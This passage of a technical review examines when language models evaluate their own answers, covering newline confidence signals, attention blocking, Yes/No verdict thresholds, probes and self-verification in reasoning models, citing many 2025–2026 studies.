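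The architecture provides another explanation. A token at layer 25 can read only the layer-24 output of earlier positions. The answer probabilities are complete only after the colon's last layer, and no later token can read that layer's output. During generation, the next position receives the chosen token but not its probability. The newline could therefore contain information about the probability only if the network had represented it at the colon in earlier layers or computed it again later. The null result shows that the rating does not depend on the colon's state, but this would also be true of many systems without a separate evaluation.

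The comparison with log-probabilities is more direct. The researchers summarized the log-probabilities of the answer tokens in six ways: their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Individually, these explain between 2.5% and 10.1% of the variance in stated confidence. Together they explain 10.0% (R² = 0.10), so they mostly contain the same information. To find what the newline adds, the researchers calculated

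R²(unique) = R²(activations and log-probabilities) − R²(log-probabilities)

At layer 40 this is 0.38, so the newline explains almost four times as much variance beyond the log-probabilities as they explain alone.

The two sources together therefore reach an R² of 0.48, well below the 0.75 that the paper gives elsewhere for the newline alone. Both values are far above 0.10, and the difference between them may come from the penalty on large weights. The analysis with log-probabilities used a fixed penalty, which may be too weak for 5,376 numbers and 3,000 trials, while the newline analysis used a penalty chosen to suit the colon before the answer.

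### Blocking attention

Steering and swaps show that a position can affect the rating, but not which later tokens read it. Attention blocking tests individual connections. In each attention step, a head at position t adds up information from earlier positions s:

output(t) = Σ_s α(t→s) · value(s)

The attention weight α(t→s) determines how much position s contributes to position t. Setting it to zero in every head blocks the direct path from s to t, but information from s can still reach t through a third position.

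To leave fewer such indirect routes, Kumaran and colleagues used a minimal prompt with only a short request for a digit from 0 to 9 between the newline and the final colon. They blocked connections in windows of 12 consecutive layers and counted how many of 500 ratings changed. They also blocked connections in the long prompt. In the table, the first position listed loses access to the second.

| Prompt | Blocked connection | Changed ratings |
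|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Final colon to newline | about 21%, at layers 30–36 |
| Minimal | Final colon to question and answer | about 10% |
| Minimal | Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Minimal | Newline to answer | about 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| Long | Final colon to newline | no effect |
| Long | Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, equal to the control |
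| Long | All later tokens to newline | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but the newline keeps its access | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| Long | The same, but the newline keeps its access | 40% |

The results from the minimal prompt suggest that information moves from the answer to the newline at layers 22 to 28, then from the newline to the final colon at layers 30 to 36. The effects are modest. Blocking the final colon's access to the newline changes about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for the control block.

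In the long prompt, blocking the final colon from reading the newline had no effect. The researchers suggest that the instruction tokens pass the newline's information on, so the final colon does not need to read the newline directly. Blocking all later tokens from reading the newline produced a 20% change, which supports this explanation.

### Is just-in-time computation ruled out?

Kumaran and colleagues say that their blocking experiments rule out just-in-time computation, because the final colon does not need direct access to the question or the answer. That follows only if all the just-in-time work happens at the final colon, which is how they define the hypothesis. But the instruction's earlier tokens can each attend to the question and the answer, start an evaluation and pass the result on to the colon. The evaluation would then still happen after the request began.

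The results from the long prompt suggest that later tokens use the answer directly. When only the newline can attend to the answer, 40% of ratings change, so the newline does not pass on everything the rating depends on. Only 20% change when no later token can attend to the newline, so the newline is not necessary for most ratings. Both the direct route and the route through the newline seem to carry much of the information.

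The instruction tokens could be using the direct route to retrieve a judgement already stored at the last answer token, rather than to evaluate the answer afresh. However, the earlier answer tokens also matter. Blocking later tokens' access to only the last answer token, while the newline keeps its access, changes 20% of ratings, and blocking their access to the whole answer changes 40%. The earlier tokens cannot contain a judgement of the complete answer, because the rest of it has not yet appeared. Later tokens may be working out the rating from the content of the answer or from partial evaluations of it. This fits partial preparation better than pure retrieval.

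The minimal prompt leaves the same gap, because the researchers did not block its instruction tokens from reading the question and answer. They also note that blocking cannot undo a transfer that happened in earlier layers, so null results need caution. A more decisive test would block every token after the newline from reading the question and answer at all layers, so that information about them could reach later tokens only through the newline. If the ratings stayed the same, the newline would contain everything needed to produce them.

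The evidence counts against the narrow version of the just-in-time hypothesis, in which the model computes its evaluation entirely at the final colon, from the raw question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in their statement about ruling it out, calling cached retrieval "the dominant rather than the sole" pathway in the settings they studied.

### A model that reasons before answering

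The researchers also tested Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter, 40-layer reasoning model from Mistral AI. It wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the rating prompt included both. It rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".

Restoring the newline recovered a substantial part of the confidence lost when the question, the reasoning and the answer were damaged. Swapping newline states also changed the ratings, mostly raising them. But erasing the newline had no more effect than erasing the next token, whereas in Gemma it partly disrupted the ratings.

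Probes show that information about the coming rating increases during the reasoning and is highest at its last token, just before the final answer, where it is about as strong as at the newline. The final colon can probably use this information when the newline is missing. Magistral's newline is therefore sufficient to influence the rating but not necessary for it, much like Gemma's newline in Yes/No verification.

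Written reasoning also makes a stored judgement harder to identify, because a signal in the reasoning may partly reflect doubts that the model has already put into words. For example, the model may write that two candidates both seem possible, and it can use that remark when it generates later tokens. The researchers checked that none of Gemma's short answers contained words such as "maybe" or "probably", but they report no such check for Magistral's reasoning.

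### Evidence from other groups

No independent group seems to have repeated the newline swaps or the attention blocking. The closest work is *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, University of Virginia, 2026), which studied Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones and selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings. They then looked for the components responsible for the difference.

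In Qwen, these were mostly feed-forward steps in layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. In Llama, they included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several later feed-forward steps. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings on two of the three question sets.

Zhao and colleagues tested individual components by changing their outputs at the last token of the prompt. Their results show where the network writes inflated confidence into the output, but not whether it had already computed that confidence at an earlier token. The two attention heads in Llama could be bringing in either a stored judgement or the raw content of the answer. The study is therefore compatible with cached retrieval but does not replicate that finding.

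*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) offers clearer evidence that a model can use earlier states. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response. When asked about it, the model usually described the word as an accident. But if they added a vector representing "bread" to the activations from before the response, the model accepted the word as intentional. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the paper describes such abilities as highly unreliable. The experiment tested judgments of whether a word was intended, not whether an answer was correct, which may be why states before the response matter here but not in Gemma's confidence ratings.

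*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for measuring uncertainty and classifies them by the stage of computation they examine: the updates that components write, the hidden states, the token probabilities or the meanings of the outputs. Each stage is computed from the one before, so it can lose information but not add any from within the network. In one example, a small Qwen model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a math question, yet its hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This supports looking inside the network, but the classification does not distinguish hidden states before the model is asked to assess its answer from those after.

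### What carries over to Yes/No verification

In both the rating and verification prompts, a newline separates the answer from the request and influences the output. The rest of the evidence differs between the two prompts. The table compares Gemma's results on trivia.

| Intervention at the newline | Stated confidence | Yes/No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring it after damage to the answer | recovers 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25 | recovers 74% of the lost d' at layer 30 |
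| Erasing it | partly disrupts the rating | no detectable effect |
| Steering it | moves the rating | not reported |
| Swapping it | moves the rating towards the donor's | not reported |
| Blocking the last token from reading it | changes about 21% of ratings in the minimal prompt | not reported |

The two recovery figures measure different things. One is the average rating on trials that began with high confidence, and the other is d'. The difference in the erasure results is harder to dismiss. A ten-class rating can show smaller changes than a Yes or No can, which could explain part of the difference, but the verdict margin is also graded, and erasing the newline hardly changed its average. Gemma may rely more on other positions when it verifies an answer than when it rates its confidence.

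The most direct test would add the confidence vector v at the newline of the verification prompt and measure the verdict margin. A shift in the margin would suggest that the confidence rating and the verdict use the same early signal. Attention blocking would then show whether this signal reaches the last token directly or through the instruction. The verification instruction is much shorter than the rating request, so a signal could bypass a block through fewer tokens.

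Two outputs can share an internal signal without being equally affected by it. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3 4B short stories, some of which lacked the information needed to answer a question. Using transcoders, which break down a feed-forward step into many mostly inactive features, they found 20 features in the middle layers that promote uncertain words such as "might". Strengthening these features by a factor of 2.5 or more corrected 32 of 34 overconfident statements. Strengthening them by a factor of three also changed 30 of 82 unjustified answers to "I don't know". But when the model rated its confidence from 1 to 5, strengthening the features brought only one of 241 overconfident ratings below 5.

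The model had already assigned an average probability of 0.95 to the rating 5 in those cases, so a moderate push could not change the output. The instructions came before the story, so the experiment doesn't show when the model judges its answer, but it is relevant to comparing ratings with verdicts. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to a margin of about 3, while Gemma's average verdict margin is 14.2. An intervention at the newline that clearly changes a confidence rating might therefore leave nearly every Yes unchanged.

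## How a graded internal signal becomes a Yes or a No

The verdict margin is graded, but the verdict is only Yes or No. Lowering the margin from 14 to 2 leaves the verdict at Yes, but a much smaller drop, from 0.5 to −0.5, changes it to No. Converting margins to verdicts can therefore introduce errors even when a model ranks right answers above wrong ones, because all the answers get the same verdict if their margins are on the same side of zero.

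### The projection and the threshold

At the last token of the prompt, the network normalizes the final-layer vector to give a state h. Its output matrix, the unembedding, holds one row of weights w for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the product w · h. The log-probability of a token v is this score minus a term that all tokens share:

log P(v) = w_v · h − log Σ_t exp(w_t · h)

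The shared term cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another, which leaves

m = log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (w_Yes − w_No) · h

The margin m measures how far the state extends along one direction, the difference between the output vectors for Yes and No. If the model has to choose between these two words, it outputs Yes when m is above zero and No when m is below zero. As *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes, m alone then also determines the probability of each answer and the entropy.

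Suppose two right answers have margins of 5 and 4, and two wrong answers have margins of 3 and 2. Both right answers rank above both wrong ones, so the AUROC is 1. But every margin is positive, so the model outputs Yes for all four and its accuracy is 50%. With a cut-off at 3.5 instead of zero, its accuracy would be 100%.

The strong correlation between Gemma's newline score and its margin does not show when the inclination towards Yes arises. If the network added the same constant to every margin after reading the instruction, the correlation would not change.

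### A model that answers YES every time

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli studied an extreme case of this failure in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). They used 600 sets of premises, made by writing out 30 logical structures in each of 20 subject areas. Each set had a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single edit. In 527 cases the edit reversed the conclusion's polarity, and in the rest it swapped names or parts of the sentence. In each prompt, they listed the premises, gave one candidate conclusion, and then asked whether it followed, YES or NO.

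Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules, and changing the order of the options made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, the model answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those answers were wrong because the conclusions were invalid and the correct answer was now YES.

The researchers then trained linear probes to predict whether a conclusion was valid, and tested each probe on a logical structure absent from its training data. At layer 18, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.964. The model's own margin, which needs no training, reached 0.887. Both figures are for predicting validity, not the model's verdict, because there is nothing to predict when the verdict never varies.

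Some of this signal comes from the conclusion alone, because a reversed sentence often sounds implausible even without its premises. Probes on states from prompts without premises still scored 0.817. The best evidence that the model compares the conclusion with the premises comes from invalid conclusions that use the same words in different roles. On these, the probes scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

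The probes read the 0.6B model's state at the answer token, YES, and the larger models' states at the last token of the prompt. Both positions come after the question, so the results are evidence about how the internal state becomes an answer, but not about when the model judged the conclusion. A probe at the last token of the candidate conclusion, which came before the question, could have tested for an earlier judgment, but Villuri and colleagues report probes only at the two later positions.

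### Moving the threshold

All 1,200 margins were positive, and their average lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Yet along the output direction, valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart (d' = 1.72). If the margins in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off between them gives an accuracy of

Φ(d'/2) = Φ(0.86) ≈ 80.5%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Villuri and colleagues obtained almost exactly this. They fitted a single threshold on 29 structures, applied it to the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, so the model had to favor YES by odds of about 19 to one before YES was the better answer.

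Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, but only because the researchers knew that half the conclusions were valid. Someone checking real answers rarely knows what share of them are right. Estimating the offset from prompts with placeholder content, a standard correction for biased outputs, gave only 55.9% accuracy. The threshold also depends on the wording. When the researchers applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the offsets were similar, but 63% to 75% if they differed by two standard deviations.

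Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. On 1,120 trials, the average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly recentered the margins. The examples also reshuffled some trials, but this did little to improve the overall ranking. Trial ranks before and after had a correlation of 0.79, part of which arises because valid conclusions score higher both times. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

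### Larger models and other wordings

The threshold problem had gone by 4 billion parameters, but a different one appeared at 8 billion.

| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Positive margins | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
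| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free responses. Its margins were well placed, but the margin describes the output only if the next token is one of those two words. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a related limit in models that write their reasoning before a verdict. Such a model has already committed to an answer in its reasoning by the time it reaches the verdict token, so the probabilities there mostly reflect copying.

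Villuri and colleagues also varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options in five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the margins moved away from zero in either direction (Spearman correlation −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance.

This is partly arithmetic, because if nearly all margins lie on one side of zero, a balanced test must give an accuracy near 50%, however good the ranking. The correlation also pools different models, and weaker models could have larger offsets. The stronger evidence comes from within each model, where the margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. For the 4B model, a fitted threshold cut the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022. Rewording the question therefore mostly moved the threshold and had little effect on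 the ranking.

### Three causes of uninformative verdicts

When a model's verdicts are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can help locate the fault. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Case | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | move the threshold |
| Misaligned | near 0.5 | high | read the internal state |
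| Absent | low | equally low | none from a better readout |

A miscalibrated model ranks the answers well but has its threshold in the wrong place. In a misaligned model, the internal state separates right answers from wrong ones along some direction, but the difference between the Yes and No output vectors points in a different direction. If the evaluation is absent, neither the model's ranking nor a linear probe separates right answers from wrong ones well. "Absent" means only that a linear probe detected no signal at the positions and layers tested, so a nonlinear signal could still exist.

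On the logic task, the 0.6B model is mainly miscalibrated and slightly misaligned. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, about 40 points above the model's. The fitted threshold recovered 31 of these points, and the remaining 9 or so required a better direction. In the 4B model, the output direction separated valid from invalid conclusions as well as the probe's direction did.

The researchers built a second task in which implausible sentences could not give away the wrong answers. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the candidate answer states where it ends up. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the candidate alone did not reveal whether it was correct, and a probe without the moves scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

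On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58. With 1,600 trials, 0.58 probably reflects a faint signal, although Villuri and colleagues classify the signal as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70. This differs from the logic result more than Villuri and colleagues suggest when they call it a smaller version. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best threshold on a margin with an AUROC of 0.59 gives only about 56% accuracy, while the probe's 0.70 corresponds to about 65%, so misalignment lowers accuracy on short paths more than the threshold does.

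One failure fits none of the three cases. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion was supported and "A" otherwise, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. The state contained the evaluation, but the model had mapped it to the wrong letters, which shifting the threshold cannot fix.

Misalignment is clear in models early in training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked the output matrix across saved training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. They gave the models phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the scores of "are" and "is", the same kind of margin as between Yes and No. By step 512, less than 1% of the way through training, a probe on the final state of Pythia 6.9B identified the correct verb form almost perfectly, while the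 model's output was still at chance.

In small models trained from scratch, raising only the output matrix's learning rate closed a similar gap sooner. A network can therefore represent a distinction before its output weights can express it. But the lag was largest early in training, and the output later caught up on several tasks. None of the tasks involved verifying an answer, so the study shows that this misalignment can happen but doesn't establish that it affects finished models such as Gemma.

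### Gemma's bias towards Yes

Gemma's tendency to accept its own trivia answers is a milder form of the same threshold problem. Its criterion c is −1.34, compared with about −6 for Qwen3-0.6B. The Qwen3-0.6B figure is converted from the offset of 4.6, which uses the spread of all margins together, whereas c uses the spread within right or wrong answers.

Some bias is also reasonable, because 75.5% of Gemma's answers are right. Under the bell-curve assumption, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

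c* = −ln(0.755 / 0.245) / d' = −1.126 / 1.67 = −0.67

Moving Gemma's cut-off there would raise its accuracy only from about 82% to 84%. But Gemma would reject about 56% of its wrong answers instead of 31%, and about 7% of its right ones instead of 2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed error is.

The bias shrinks when Gemma checks foils, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it is not a fixed property. But their figures are also consistent with a fixed cut-off. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the average right and wrong answers, so it changes when wrong answers become easier to reject, even if the cut-off stays where it is. The foil conditions contain no right answers, so the acceptance rate for right answers presumably comes from Gemma's own. The published values of d' and c imply that this rate is between 98% and 99% both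 in the main experiment, where Gemma checks its own answers (c = −1.34), and for the hard foils (c = −0.78), which puts the cut-off about two standard deviations below the average right answer in both cases.

A fixed threshold therefore explains the change for hard foils. It does not fully explain the change for unrelated foils. There, c = −0.14 implies that Gemma accepted 99.6% of right answers, although estimates from such extreme rates are unreliable. The prompt's wording also changed from "Your answer" to "The candidate's answer", and rewording clearly moved the threshold in Villuri and colleagues' experiments.

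A model can lean towards Yes for several reasons. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models about moral dilemmas and independently varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which option came first, and which labels stood for the answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking scored −0.70 for the word "yes", meaning it leaned away from that word, and −0.21 for the position of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off, had almost no preference for either word but scored 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever its label.

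Huang's results show that such biases persist in models much larger than Qwen3-0.6B. They do not show how well the models rank answers, because moral dilemmas have no answer key and Huang measured only outputs. Gemma's bias could likewise come from the letter Y, its position in "Y/N", or a preference for confirming an answer. Kumaran and colleagues always used the same format, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

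### Wrong verdicts with a correct evaluation inside

Qwen3-0.6B gave 600 wrong verdicts on the balanced logic test, and a single threshold would have corrected most of them, so a wrong verdict does not show that the network failed to evaluate the answer. On the long ant paths, the same wrong YES came with almost no detectable evaluation. We therefore can't tell from a wrong YES alone whether the network evaluated the answer.

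Even when a model evaluates an answer well, problems other than the threshold can make its verdict wrong. When Jang and colleagues asked whether an answer was incorrect, or made No mean correct, the models' verdicts became much less reliable. They tracked one kind of readout, fitted under the ordinary question, across the layers. Halfway through the network, it predicted correctness about equally well under the ordinary question, the negated question and the reversed code, with AUROCs of 0.786, 0.783 and 0.781. At 90% of the depth, its AUROC was 0.813 under the ordinary question, but only 0.632 under negation and 0.648 under the reversed code.

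The change in meaning thus disrupted the readout only in the later layers, after the evaluation was available. Changing only the symbols, for example from Yes/No to A/B, had little effect. Adding the readout's direction to the activations at an intermediate layer moved the verdict towards "correct" in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, with both Yes/No and A/B. These results support the view that the network first evaluates the answer and then converts the result into the requested word. However, this sequence runs through the layers at the end of the prompt, so the results do not show whether the evaluation existed before the question.

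### High probe scores without hidden knowledge

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) point out in *Loop as a Bridge* that the model's verdict is a function of its final state, so the best possible probe of that state can never do worse than the verdict. For a choice between Yes and No, a linear probe can match the verdict by using the same output direction and a threshold of zero. A probe can also outperform the verdict, because researchers can choose its layer, weights and cut-off using correct labels, which the model does not have when it answers.

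In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, most of the information was available in the log-probabilities of YES and NO, so calling the difference hidden knowledge can mislead by suggesting that the model withholds something. They therefore recommend comparing every probe with the margin and with a corrected threshold. They also found that a probe can predict correctness without detecting any evaluation by the model. When models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the internal states did.

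A smaller gap between probe and verdict is not always an improvement. Chen and colleagues tested Ouro, a model that passes its state through the same layers several times. With more passes, its stated verdicts generally became more accurate while the probes slowly became less accurate, so the gap narrowed partly because there was less for a probe to find.

Even a real internal signal may be a poor predictor of what the model does next. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an intermediate result with a wrong one. Probes detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings. But on the altered problems, the same probes were near chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying, though the probes may only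 have detected that a number did not fit.

Gemma's newline probe passes the corresponding test because it also predicts which wrong answers Gemma will accept. It therefore tracks more than whether an answer is wrong.

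## When checking needs computation after the instruction

Judging a short trivia answer takes little more than recalling a fact and comparing it with the answer. Other answers take many steps to check, and the model may be unable to finish by the newline, so it matters how much more checking it can do after reading the instruction.

### Depth and written tokens

Each layer of a transformer builds on the one below, so the longest chain of dependent steps from the prompt to a one-token verdict has one step per layer, or 62 in Gemma 3 27B. A longer instruction does not lengthen this chain, and the newline's vector passes through the same number of layers. But the instruction adds tokens, and the model can process the question and the answer at each of them in parallel, then combine the results at the last one.

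A written check adds depth as well. Each token the model writes goes back into the network at the first layer, so a verdict that follows n written tokens can depend on a chain of up to

(n + 1) × L

layers, where L is the number of layers. With 20 written tokens, Gemma's limit rises from 62 layers to 1,302. The link between one pass and the next is narrow, because only the identity of the chosen token returns to the first layer. An intermediate result gains this extra depth only if the model puts it into words or numbers.

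Short factual answers hardly need the extra depth. The network can start recalling the author of a novel while it processes the question, and then only has to compare that name with the answer. Long calculations need more depth because each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, the claim that 47 × 86 = 4,142 has the right last digit, because 7 × 6 = 42, but finding the error requires the whole multiplication, which gives 4,042. A network with too few layers for the multiplication may have to rely on cues like the last digit. In Villuri and colleagues' grid task, the signal a probe could find was already faint for paths of four to six moves.

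The network can check many steps of a multi-step argument in parallel, each at its own position, if the prompt contains every step. If the prompt contains only the conclusion, the network has to reconstruct the steps in order.

### Arithmetic errors in small models

A model may rely on a shallow cue even when the full check is easy. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers, such as how many apples Jane has if she starts with 5 and gets 8 more. The prompt included a solution with an equation (5 + 8 = 13) and a closing sentence (Jane has 13 apples). It ended with "The above reasoning is", and the model had to continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

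The researchers inserted a wrong number into the equation, into the closing sentence, or into both. They paired each faulty solution with a correct one and counted a pair as a success only if the model judged both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
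| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models produced the right sum every time they were asked to complete the equation, but they accepted most solutions that stated the same wrong sum twice. The contrast was clearest in Qwen 2.5 Math, which detected nearly every mismatch between the two numbers but almost no errors when the numbers matched.

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a fast approximation to activation patching to find the components responsible. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the number in the closing sentence. Some attention heads there, which the researchers call consistency heads, attend strongly to the digits in the equation when those digits match the ones in the closing sentence. A linear probe could reliably recover the correct sum only in higher layers, so the comparison happens before the sum is fully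 available.

Two interventions support this explanation. In the first, the researchers ran the models on solutions with the same error in both places, but replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads with patterns from solutions that had an error only in the equation. Accuracy improved markedly in all four models. However, the researchers also multiplied the replacement patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, even though attention weights normally sum to 1. The result shows that these heads can control the verdict, but it may exaggerate their normal influence.

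The second intervention supplied the missing sum. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, and every sum in the solutions, right or wrong, lay between 10 and 19, so any error was in the second digit. At the first digit, the upper layers predict what the second should be. The researchers took the layer 22 vector at the first digit and added it to the layer 1 vector at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but by less in Llama. A written check could have a similar effect, because writing "13" would also feed the finished sum back into the lowest layers.

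Lack of depth is probably not the whole explanation. Qwen has 28 layers, so the last token could read the sum from layer 22 and still have a few layers left to compare it with the printed number. The model apparently has not learned to do this. The comparison between models is also inconclusive. Phi-3 Mini represents the sum fairly well in its middle layers and detects the most repeated errors, but Qwen 2.5 Math also represents it there to some extent and detects the fewest.

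The circuit's location fits partial preparation best, because the model computes a cue at the answer and turns it into a verdict at the end of the prompt. A stored verdict based only on whether the numbers match would look much the same. The experiment can't establish the timing, because the request to look for mistakes came before the solution. The consistency heads may compare numbers in any text, or only when the model expects to check them.

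### Checks inside written reasoning

Reasoning models often interrupt their written work with remarks such as "wait" or "double-check". In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split this text at such remarks, so that each piece ended in an intermediate answer. They trained a small classifier to predict whether each answer was correct, using the model's last-layer vector at the end of the piece. The model computes this vector before it writes its next check.

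For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. On MATH, the classifier's accuracy was 79% at the end of a piece and about 69% halfway through, so some of the signal was present before the intermediate answer. Information about the upcoming rating also increased during Magistral's reasoning.

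Zhang and colleagues then tested whether further reasoning was useful by stopping the model at the first intermediate answer that the classifier scored as at least 85% likely to be correct. This saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when the model continued as usual. A threshold of 90% saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Checks written after a high score therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

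Further reasoning did help with other answers. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while a classifier-based rule that used a similar number of tokens gave 87.4%. The researchers conclude that the model does not fully use its own signal. The model may still use the signal to decide when to stop, but require more certainty than their rule did. They tested early stopping with only one model and one dataset, and they needed known answers to train the classifier.

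In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model checks its answers in writing. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The model writes one attempt after another and labels each "(this works)" or "(not" followed by the target number. In all but the first few layers, a linear probe on the activations just before the label usually predicts which label will follow with more than 90% accuracy.

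The signal therefore appears before the model writes the label, but by then little is left to evaluate. The model has already written out the arithmetic and its result, and the target is in the prompt, so the check only compares two numbers. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of 576 attention heads attend to the target when an attempt succeeds. Switching off three of them, all in layer 17, almost always made the model label a correct solution as wrong and keep searching.

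A larger model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, behaved differently when Lee and colleagues switched off 351 of its 1,920 heads. It usually labelled a correct solution as wrong and then corrected itself in writing, for example with "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The researchers suggest that the larger model has a more extensive verification circuit. But they describe switching the heads off when the model was about to write a label, so the heads may have been working again when it wrote the correction.

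Checking a long argument can also require finding the step where it failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied this in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They cut each piece of reasoning off at various steps, sampled several continuations from each point, and recorded the share p̂(t) that reached the right answer. The step at which a wrong solution becomes unrecoverable is then

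t* = min { t : max p̂(t′) ≤ 0.1 over all t′ ≥ t }

In other words, from that step on, the success rate never again exceeds 10%.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model wrote checking or backtracking sentences, reached 0.77 to 0.78. In the 8B model, the probe gave a better than even chance of being right to 81% of the solutions that became unrecoverable partway through, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that remained recoverable throughout. No single probe located the failing step better than a rule that predicted a late step from the length of the reasoning alone.

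The model may still evaluate individual steps. Whether a solution is recoverable depends partly on what the model writes later, which its state at that step may not determine. Subhnil and colleagues also did not compare activations just before and after a written check. They took their probe scores at the end of the reasoning, so the scores already reflect any checks written along the way and do not measure how much those checks add.

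### Changes to the prompt

Probes assume that a direction in the activations keeps its meaning when the text changes. Two studies tested how far this holds, although neither changed an instruction that followed the answer. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before a hypothesis and measured how it affected a truth probe's output for the hypothesis:

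premise effect = p(hypothesis after the premise) − p(hypothesis alone)

They also negated the premise, or replaced it with an unrelated one or with random characters. In models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to relevant premises, but often also to text that should have made no difference. Moving the premise's representation along the truth direction also changed the hypothesis's position along it, which suggests that the models use this direction when drawing inferences.

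These results show that a state's position along a direction depends on earlier text, but not that the direction itself changes. The premise could influence the hypothesis only because it came first. A verification instruction comes after the answer, so it cannot influence the answer in this way.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, compared the directions themselves. The study was about whether a model represents that someone is testing it, not whether it represents truth. Noël paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of describing ordinary use, and placed the same task text inside every framing. The difference between the average activations for the two framings in a pair gave one direction, so each model had 36.

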